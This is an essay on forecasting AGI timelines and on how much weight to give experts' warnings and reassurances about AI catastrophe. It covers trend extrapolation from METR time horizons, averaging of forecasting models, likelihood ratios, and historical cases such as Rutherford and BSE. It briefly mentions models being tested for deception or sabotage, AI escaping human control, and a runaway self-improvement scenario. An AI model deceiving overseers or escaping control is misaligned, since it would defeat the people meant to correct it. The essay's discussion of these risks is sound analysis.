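The simplest method treats each year as one attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect from such attempts if every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely at the start. If the chance is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). For n + m failures the average is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of m more failures after n, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is therefore:

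m/(n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2026 they had gone 70 years without AGI, so the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12.3%. If a forecaster starts instead in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom, the chance is 10/25, or 40%. The two estimates differ only because of the start year, even though both forecasters agree about everything AI can do today. Counting in months instead of years changes the first estimate only from 12.3% to 12.5%.

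Both start years are open to criticism. Counting from 1956 includes decades when computers were far too slow for a serious attempt. 2012 looks like a natural start only because we know that neural networks later succeeded. A forecaster could also count effort instead of time. If the next ten years will contain as much AI research as all previous years, n and m are equal and the chance is about 50%.

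### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule also gives absurd answers at the beginning. In 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, addressed this by letting the forecaster choose a lower chance, f, for the first year. In the simplest version, the chance of AGI in the next m years, after n years without it, is m/(n + m + 1/f − 1), which is Laplace's rule when f is 1/2. With f at 1 in 100, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 5.6% counting from 1956 and 8.1% counting from 2012. The start year now matters much less, but the forecaster has to defend the choice of f. The forecaster can also set the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

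Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible settings gave between 1% and 18%. In 2021 this was a useful check on people who called AGI within fifteen years absurd, and on people who called it nearly certain. But the method ignores everything that has happened in AI except the absence of AGI, so a year of dramatic progress lowers the estimate as much as a year of no progress. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the framework, called the framework useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI was or why its chance of success should apply to all later ones. That is too harsh for a starting figure, but by 2026 far better evidence was available to add to it.

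### Extending a trend

Much of that evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. A four-hour horizon means four hours of human work, however long the AI runs.

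As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks.

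Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can count the doublings left before some target and multiply by the doubling time. In early 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave the historical doubling time as about 210 days, which would put year-long tasks in spring 2030. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a more recent METR estimate of 129 days, based on models since 2023, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2028.

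The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months at the faster rate. Ballerano (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* that by September the tests gave no reliable figures beyond about 16 hours, because the best models succeeded at nearly all the long tasks available. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

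It is also unclear what horizon would amount to AGI, or even to the automation of programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, that judgement alone moves the forecast date about seven months earlier.

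### How a trend can bend

Small changes in the doubling time add up. If every doubling takes 129 days, the 7.4 doublings take 2.6 years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 1.9 years, and if each takes 10% more, they take 3.6 years. The doubling time cannot keep shrinking at that rate for long, because the horizon would become infinite after about three and a half years.

The main reason to expect acceleration is that AI now helps build AI. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR had unusually deep access to the company, which makes this better evidence than the company's own statements. But outsiders can't check all of it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards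 Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

Progress could also slow. A company can shift more of its computing budget to a successful training method, but only until that method takes up most of the budget. Chips, electricity or investors' money could run short, and governments could intervene.

Test results may also follow a different trend from useful work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark them. Inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group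 Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results are good evidence against reading a time horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do. They are weaker evidence about timing, since performance on messy work might lag behind the tests by a few years and still rise quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

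### Mixing models

A forecaster who can't choose between models can give each a weight and average their probabilities. Suppose one model extends the recent trend and gives a 60% chance of AGI by some date, another assumes a slowdown and gives 20%, and a third uses only the long history of failure and gives 5%. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined chance is:

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.37

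When models disagree about AI timelines, a forecaster should average their probabilities rather than their predicted dates. If one model predicts AGI around 2029 and another around 2060, the average date is in the mid-2040s, which may be unlikely under both models. Averaging the probabilities keeps a substantial chance of AGI around each predicted date.

The weights should change when the models' predictions succeed or fail. Suppose AI research speeds up sharply, and the three models had put the probability of this at 40%, 10% and 5%. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives new weights of 83%, 12.5% and 4%. The combined chance of AGI by the date rises from 37% to 53%, although each model's forecast stays the same.

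*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, weights three ways of forecasting the automation of coding, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the third, which is the easiest to follow, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed would double every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times programmers' unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. An earlier METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its method made these figures too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the forecast date of full automation by a year.

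All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the methods are less independent than they look. Each only sets the target for the same underlying model, so an error in the rest of that model would affect all three.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They kept the model but used only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff was February 2027, while most of their simpler extrapolations pointed to between July 2027 and mid-2028. I would put more weight on the simpler extrapolations, because the matching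 futures were rare, fast ones and the group could not establish why the model had been wrong. However, the simpler extrapolations also depend on a few months of data.

### Why uncertainty does not favour late dates

Doubt about the models should widen a forecast in both directions, though people sometimes treat it as a reason to expect AGI later. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in about ten years and is 80% sure that it will take between 7 and 14. Another has the same central estimate but trusts the models less, and gives an 80% range of 3 to 33 years. The second forecaster sees a 10% chance of AGI within three years, which the first puts near zero, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 33. If the central date stays the same, greater uncertainty raises the chance of AGI by any earlier date and lowers the chance by any later one.

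The August forecasts from the AI Futures Project show the same pattern. Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead both gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2027. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, while Halstead gave a 50% chance by January 2029 and a 90% chance by January 2050. The late end of such a forecast usually stretches further than the early end because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take a century.

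A forecaster can still have good reasons to expect a late date, such as evidence that chips will run short. But ignorance is not a reason to expect either a late date or an early one.

### Four forecasters compared

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, Ege Erdil is a researcher there, and Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on a podcast. Their forecasts look far apart, partly because they are about different events.

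| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks that most people can | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
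| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes an interview in which Legg said minimal AGI could be about two years away. He expected full AGI, which could do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Hassabis sets a similarly high bar for AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that he proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to discover general relativity. Hassabis expects full AGI sooner than Legg does, though Legg's estimate for minimal AGI can make him seem more optimistic. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, Legg's forecast puts full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033, while Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029.

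Hassabis's estimate has also moved quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he forecast human-level AI in five to ten years, and in May 2026 he forecast it for around 2030. He acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to be careful about treating its tone as evidence.

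Other definitions lead to much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, an expert panel's median forecast is 2050 for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. Forecasters may also be predicting different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, separates the first existence of a capability from its wide use and its effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories, for example, took decades to become more productive after they adopted electricity, though software spreads much faster.

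Forecasters can disagree even when they use the same definitions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel asked Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Their crux, the question whose answer would change at least one side's mind, was whether a "software-only singularity" is likely. In this scenario, AI finds ways to get more out of a fixed supply of chips, and the improved AI finds more, for long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. The process would fizzle out if improvements became harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to make the scenario likely.

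Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but that view changed within months. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) attributes much of the change to how fast AI advanced in mathematics, where it solves well-defined problems by persisting and connecting ideas from different fields, without needing to invent profound new theories. Patel thinks AI research rewards exactly this kind of work, because a company can adopt any change that makes training more efficient, even if no one understands why it works.

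The analogy is plausible but incomplete, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may require an expensive full-scale experiment. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that AI will soon be superhuman at the engineering behind large models, but expects this to make experiments easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. Evidence on whether faster engineering leads to better ideas would therefore help settle this dispute more than another record on a coding test.

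### What scenarios add

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios governments should prepare for. Military planners work out how they would respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. A scenario can also describe a break from the trend that an extrapolation would miss, such as AI taking over AI research or a collapse in investment. And it can show how an outcome depends on what people do. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that.

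Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable, so readers can easily mistake a detailed scenario for a likely one. The choice of scenarios also reflects the planners' assumptions. The RAND review mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue and does not develop the case in which AI stagnates.

Planners can guard against both problems by deciding in advance what evidence would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Patel's essay cites an Anthropic figure relevant to the second criterion. Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though leading work may not mean the same as substantially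 automating it.

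## How far an expert's word should change a listener's mind

A listener who cannot check a timeline model can still treat an expert's statement as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on what the expert would have said if the opposite were true. A listener learns nothing from a warning or reassurance about AI that the expert would have given whatever the facts were.

### Working out the update

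The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times as probable the evidence is if a claim is true as it is if the claim is false. A listener multiplies their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio to get their new odds.

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless people take further precautions. The odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A researcher then warns of such a catastrophe. The listener thinks 40% of researchers like this one would give the warning if the danger were real, and 10% would give it if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the new odds are 4 to 49 and the new probability is 4/53, or about 7.5%.

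A warning can be stronger evidence if the speaker loses something by giving it. If researchers have to give up a well-paid job to speak out, fewer will do so whether or not the danger is real, but the loss should mostly deter those whose evidence is weak. If 16% would still speak when the danger is real and only 1% when it is not, a warning is 16 times as likely when the danger is real, and hearing one raises a listener's probability of danger from 2% to about 25%.

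An expert's sacrifice mainly shows that the expert is sincere. If the evidence would convince 60% of researchers when the danger is real and 15% when it is not, proof that one of them sincerely believes in the danger should multiply a listener's odds that it is real by only 4. To multiply those odds by 16, the sacrifice must also be large enough to deter sincere people who have weak evidence.

A reassurance that is four times as likely if there is no danger has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. On its own, it lowers the listener's estimated chance of danger from 2% to about 0.5%. After the first warning, it lowers the estimate from 7.5% back to exactly 2%.

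An expert's warning is rarely exactly as informative as the same expert's reassurance. If 40% of researchers would warn when the danger is real and 10% when it is not, and the rest would reassure, then a reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, which lowers a listener's 2% estimate of the danger only to 1.3%. A habitual alarmist might warn 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. A warning from the alarmist would raise the 2% estimate only to 2.4%, but a reassurance would lower it to 0.5%. Listeners should therefore take most notice when experts depart from what they usually say.

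Two listeners can agree on how strong a warning is and still disagree about the danger. A warning that raises one listener's estimate of the risk from 2% to 7.5% raises the other's from 20% to 50%.

### Copies and independent witnesses

A second warning adds to the first only if it contains new information. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers would be a mistake even if each of them were as reliable as the guru. If X and Y are the statements of two experts who both assert a claim H, the likelihood ratio for the pair is:

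P(X|H)/P(X|not H) × P(Y|X and H)/P(Y|X and not H)

The first fraction is the ratio for the first expert alone. A blind follower always repeats the first expert, so both parts of the second fraction are 1 and the follower adds nothing. Goldman shows that this can hold even when the follower doesn't always copy. Someone who repeats the first expert's claims 40% of the time, whether they are true or false, also adds nothing.

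In the earlier example, a second warning that copies the first leaves the probability at 7.5%, while a fully independent one with a ratio of 4 raises it to 25%. Most real cases lie in between. If the second researcher, having heard the first, would agree 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, the second warning has a ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability to about 11%.

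Experts can be partly independent even when one has heard the other. The second might have run a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons and been ready to reject them. A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and think more independently. Agreement among AI researchers who worry because they all read the same book should count for less than agreement among independent thinkers, and so should agreement among researchers who are calm because their colleagues are.

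How a warning reached the listener also matters. A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* pointed out that someone who predicted a slump for every major city would be right about a few of them. Suppose that, out of 1,000 researchers, 1% would quit their jobs to warn the public if there were no danger, and 16% would if there were. A journalist looking for one such researcher would almost certainly find one either way, so a single warning found this way is almost no evidence of danger. The number of warnings is informative, because the listener should expect about 10 if there is no danger and about 160 if there is.

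### When a precaution is worth its cost

The threshold of 1 in 8,300 in the earlier example of a safety measure follows from a general rule. A precaution pays when the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent:

p > C/L

The cost C of a precaution is certain, but its benefit L comes only with probability p, so the benefit averages pL. If the precaution would prevent only part of the loss, L is that part.

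Expert testimony changes what a listener should do only if it moves p across this threshold. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is worthwhile at 2%, before any expert has spoken. One that costs 5% becomes worthwhile after the first warning and stops being worthwhile after an equally informative reassurance. One that costs 20% would be worthwhile only after the warning with a ratio of 16. A reader of the political writer Richard Hanania argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is right for precautions that cost less than 2% of the loss, but one that costs 10% would be worthwhile only at the 17% chance.

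The probability in the formula is the risk if nobody takes the precaution, but many forecasts estimate a different risk. Another of Hanania's readers noted that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Someone who expects regulation to prevent a disaster can honestly forecast a low risk, so quoting that forecast as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake.

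### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The likelihood ratios above are invented, and a listener needs some basis for choosing real ones. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Many of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether they are true. Outsiders can still see how experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes and the other never replies, this is a modest sign that the first knows more. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because debaters can practise them.

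Experts' credentials, like their agreement, may reflect copied opinions. Goldman treats a qualification as a form of agreement, because the people who award it check that the candidate accepts what they regard as the field's basic facts and methods. A listener who counts both an expert's prizes and the approval of the colleagues who awarded them may be counting the same opinion twice.

In discussing experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This is a good reason to give less weight to a favourable conclusion from a company and more to an unfavourable one, though it doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, because companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs. A bias that affects a whole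 field is harder to detect, because every expert in the field whom a listener might consult shares it. AI company staff have an obvious financial interest in the technology, but that interest could lead them either to play down its dangers or to exaggerate its power.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. Novices can identify experts by their record of such predictions, and can then extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. This works for forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but not for forecasts of extinction, because there is no track record by which novices could identify the first experts.

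*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises readers to compare the two sides' arguments for themselves and to treat explanations of why experts disagree as an afterthought. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach extremely unpromising, because training gives experts a large advantage over novices. Both positions seem too strong for AI. An outsider can't assess a claim about how training shapes a model's goals, but can often notice that a conclusion about extinction depends on an assumption about politics, where AI researchers have no special authority.

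### When intuition deserves trust

Experts often rely on judgements they cannot fully explain. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first they could not describe how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and found that the nurses were responding to real signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders can feel just as confident in their judgements with much less reason.

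Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain the difference. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career studying errors of intuition and Gary Klein had spent one studying its successes, and they found to their surprise that they mostly agreed. An intuition deserves trust if it meets two conditions:

- **A regular environment.** There must be stable relationships between signs that people can observe and what happens next.
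- **A chance to learn it.** The expert must have had long practice, with quick and clear feedback.

Predictions of share prices fail the first condition, because the current price already reflects any public information that could predict the future price. Long-term political forecasts fail it too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at making them than untrained newspaper readers.

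AI researchers meet both conditions for some judgements about capabilities. Someone who trains models every week, and soon sees whether each change improved the results, can develop a reliable feel for which changes will work. Researchers meet the conditions much less well when they forecast what AI will do in three years, because few have made many such forecasts and seen the results, and the methods keep changing. Those who test models for deception or sabotage get feedback about misbehaviour in existing systems, which may make them good at predicting it in the next one. No researcher meets either condition for judging the risk of catastrophe, whether they are warning about it or offering reassurance.

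An expert who is skilled at one of these tasks may not be skilled at another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting rain than hail. Professionals often fail to notice where their skill ends, and their confidence is a poor guide because it depends largely on how well their information fits together, even when that information is flimsy. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' or even than chance. The nurses are a good reason to reject this as a general claim, though it may well be true of forecasts of catastrophe.

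Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician became known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands. Warnings about AI could have the reverse effect, by prompting precautions that prevent the predicted harm. A developer who then sees one model after another cause no disaster may wrongly conclude that the warnings were foolish.

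These conditions apply to intuition, and an explicit argument can succeed without them, as astronomers' calculations of asteroid risk do. When an AI researcher offers a strong feeling about extinction, a listener should give it little weight and ask for the argument.

### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R.P. Eddy, a former National Security Council official, tried to identify true warnings more directly. Their book *Warnings* (2017) studies experts who predicted disasters and were ignored, such as the engineers who said New Orleans could flood. They call these people Cassandras, after the Greek prophetess whom nobody believed. The resulting checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", has 24 factors in four groups, and users score each group as high, medium, low or absent (The Washington Times, 2017).

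| Group | Examples of factors | What they mainly help to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | The event has never happened before, or sounds outlandish | Whether people will ignore the warning |
| The decision makers | Nobody is clearly responsible, or leaders have other plans | Whether anyone will act |
| The predictor | A proven expert who relies on data and feels a duty to speak | Partly whether the warning is true |
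| The critics | They have money at stake, or reject the warning without addressing the data | Partly whether the warning is true |

Clarke told Big Think that the predictor matters most. He said a Cassandra has an international reputation in the field, often runs the programme that collects the data, and has usually never predicted a disaster before. Clarke adds in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* that Cassandras hand their data to other experts and challenge them to find a mistake.

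The checklist's main weakness is that its makers chose as their past Cassandras only people who turned out to be right. To calculate a likelihood ratio, they would also need to know how often the same factors appear in false warnings. If nine in ten true Cassandras rely on data and so do nine in ten mistaken ones, a listener can't use reliance on data to tell them apart. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by someone who picks shares for a living, makes this point about the book's chapter on the near-collapse of Citigroup. Thousands of equally competent people warn about particular companies, and the reviewer ignores most of them because the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones.

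The reviewer also applied the checklist to one of the book's own success stories, the warnings that the financier Bernie Madoff was running a fraud. The warning scored low, the decision makers moderate, the predictor high and the critics low, so the reviewer would have given this true warning somewhat low priority. Clarke and Eddy would probably have scored it differently, but if careful readers get such different results from a test, it is not much use.

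In an article based on the book, Clarke and Eddy ask whether Yudkowsky is a modern Cassandra and leave the question open. Some of the checklist's factors fit his warning about AI well. Human extinction has no precedent and sounds outlandish, no organisation is clearly responsible for preventing it, and Yudkowsky plainly feels a duty to speak. Clarke and Eddy also describe a "wait and see" policy as satisficing, or settling for a merely adequate response, which the checklist counts as a fault in decision makers. But these factors would be present whether or not the danger was real.

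The factors more closely related to truth are harder to apply. Clarke and Eddy mention that Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk share the concern, but by Clarke's own standard a Cassandra should be an expert in the field of the warning, and Hawking was a physicist. Critics also have no data on extinction to examine, and their failure to find a mistake in a claim that can't yet be tested is weak evidence for it. The book said that nearly all the relevant experts expected an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement by AI, within seventy years, but according to Bayesian Investor's review, fewer than half did.

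### Whether disagreeing experts should move towards each other

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason, apart from the disagreement itself, to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident. Conciliationists think this applies to disagreements in general and that peers should move towards each other's views.

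Opponents of conciliationism argue that people should believe what the evidence supports. Thomas Kelly has argued that if one person reasoned correctly and the other did not, their positions are not equal, even if they look equal from outside. Many able philosophers also reject conciliationism, so by its own rule its supporters should become less sure of it.

The two friends can settle their dispute with a calculator, and they agree about almost everything else. But people who disagree about extinction from AI also tend to disagree about timelines, how easily developers can correct a system, and how much power intelligence brings. Adam Elga, who defends giving peers equal weight, points out that in such cases each side may have reason to doubt that the other is a peer. This may explain why long debates about AI often change few minds. It doesn't help a listener decide whom to believe, because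 both sides can give the same reason for discounting the other.

Experts who agree to average their probabilities still need to choose how to average them. Suppose one gives catastrophe a probability of 25% and the other 0.1%, like the two groups in the study that Lohn used. The ordinary average is about 12.6%. If they average the logarithms of their odds instead, they get about 1.8%.

Experts who move their estimates toward their colleagues' views can also mislead listeners by hiding what each expert found independently. According to the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Geoffrey Hinton's "independent personal assessment" puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%, but in 2026 he called a figure of 10% within a decade not unreasonable. The different time frames might explain the whole gap. But if Hinton lowered his figure partly out of respect for colleagues such as Yann LeCun,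 a listener who averages it with LeCun's view will count LeCun's view twice. Interviewers should therefore ask experts what they would believe if they had not heard anyone else's opinion.

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement infers from the disagreement among experts that AI must be an immature field, because experts in a mature one do not normally disagree this much about how a machine works. In most fields, immaturity would be comforting. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding them. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the disagreement reassuring, but it supports uncertainty more than it supports the near-certainty of doom in the book's title, unless developers' ignorance is itself enough to make disaster likely, which is the point in dispute.

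### One warning and one dismissal

The warning in that book and a dismissal by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni are a useful test because they address the same question. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone had to say what was happening even if it put people off. Etzioni had argued in 2020 that visible signs would precede human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, limited versions of the Turing test, and AI that can formulate its own learning problems.

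Neither statement was surprising. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that Yudkowsky had been making the case for almost two decades, and Etzioni was a well-known sceptic. Both would probably have said much the same whatever had happened in the previous year, so their likelihood ratios should be close to 1. But nobody can observe what either would have said if the facts had been different, and a listener who already agrees with one of them will tend to overestimate how strongly that person's statement counts as evidence.

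The arguments themselves are more informative. Etzioni thinks people can wait for the signs and then act. Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that by the time an AI looks as though it might be smarter than people, far smarter ones will soon follow. They therefore disagree about how much time will pass between a clear sign and a system that nobody can control. Goldman's advice to see who answers whom slightly favours Yudkowsky. When Etzioni answered an earlier book about superintelligence with a survey of AI researchers, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that he had not addressed the book's argument. But this test rewards persistence, because people who have spent decades on a question will have an answer to everything, while critics who think it silly will leave many points unanswered.

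Etzioni has stronger credentials than Yudkowsky. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) dismisses Yudkowsky as self-taught and compares him to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famines. However, a career in building AI qualifies someone much less to judge whether it will escape control than to judge what it can do. Comparing the two men's interests doesn't clearly favour either, since Yudkowsky founded an institute devoted to the danger and Etzioni ran one devoted to building AI.

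Etzioni's list is useful because outsiders can check it. Language models have since mastered the limited Turing tests, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. By Etzioni's own standard, a listener should now think human-level AI is closer and give less weight to the 2020 reassurance about timing. The signs are not evidence about whether such AI would be deadly. Yudkowsky's prediction is harder to check because he gave no date when Clarke and Eddy interviewed him, saying that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away.

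Clarke and Eddy's checklist is unfair to Etzioni because it counts a dismissal only as a possible reason people ignore a true warning, and offers no way to identify a critic who is right. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply equally to warnings and dismissals, and they give no weight to intuitions about catastrophe, whether from Etzioni or from the man giving the warning.

A listener might reasonably give Yudkowsky's warning a likelihood ratio of 2 and Etzioni's dismissal one of 1/2. These cancel out, so someone who began with a 2% estimate of the risk would still be at 2%. Precautions that cost less than 2% of the loss they would prevent would still be worth taking, but the listener would need better evidence than either man's word to justify more expensive ones.

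## Historical warnings and reassurances whose outcome is known

We don't yet know whether Yudkowsky or Etzioni was closer to the truth about extinction. But experts have made equally confident statements about atomic power, infected beef, earthquakes and famine, and events have since shown who was right. These cases are good evidence of how experts go wrong, but not of how often they do.

### Rutherford and the chain reaction

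In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". A newspaper report of the speech annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London. By his own later account, he was out walking soon afterwards when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could set off another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. After 80 doublings there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

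Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. Physicists at the time fired charged particles at atoms and nearly all of them missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. He was wrong to assume that no other method could work. But Szilard knew of no element that would behave as he imagined, and his search for one failed. Chemists in Berlin did not find that uranium atoms could split until December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later. A well-informed listener in 1933 had reason to doubt anyone who called the idea impossible, but no strong reason to believe Szilard.

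### British beef

British officials recognised bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") in November 1986. It resembled scrapie, a sheep disease with no record of harming people, and the Ministry of Agriculture assumed BSE would be harmless to people too. As van Zwanenberg and Millstone recount in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, the ministry's staff knew this was a guess. One senior official told colleagues in early 1988 that "we cannot say there is no risk". In May 1990 the government's scientific advisers warned that nobody could justify a categorical statement of safety. A few weeks later the agriculture minister told parliament of "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

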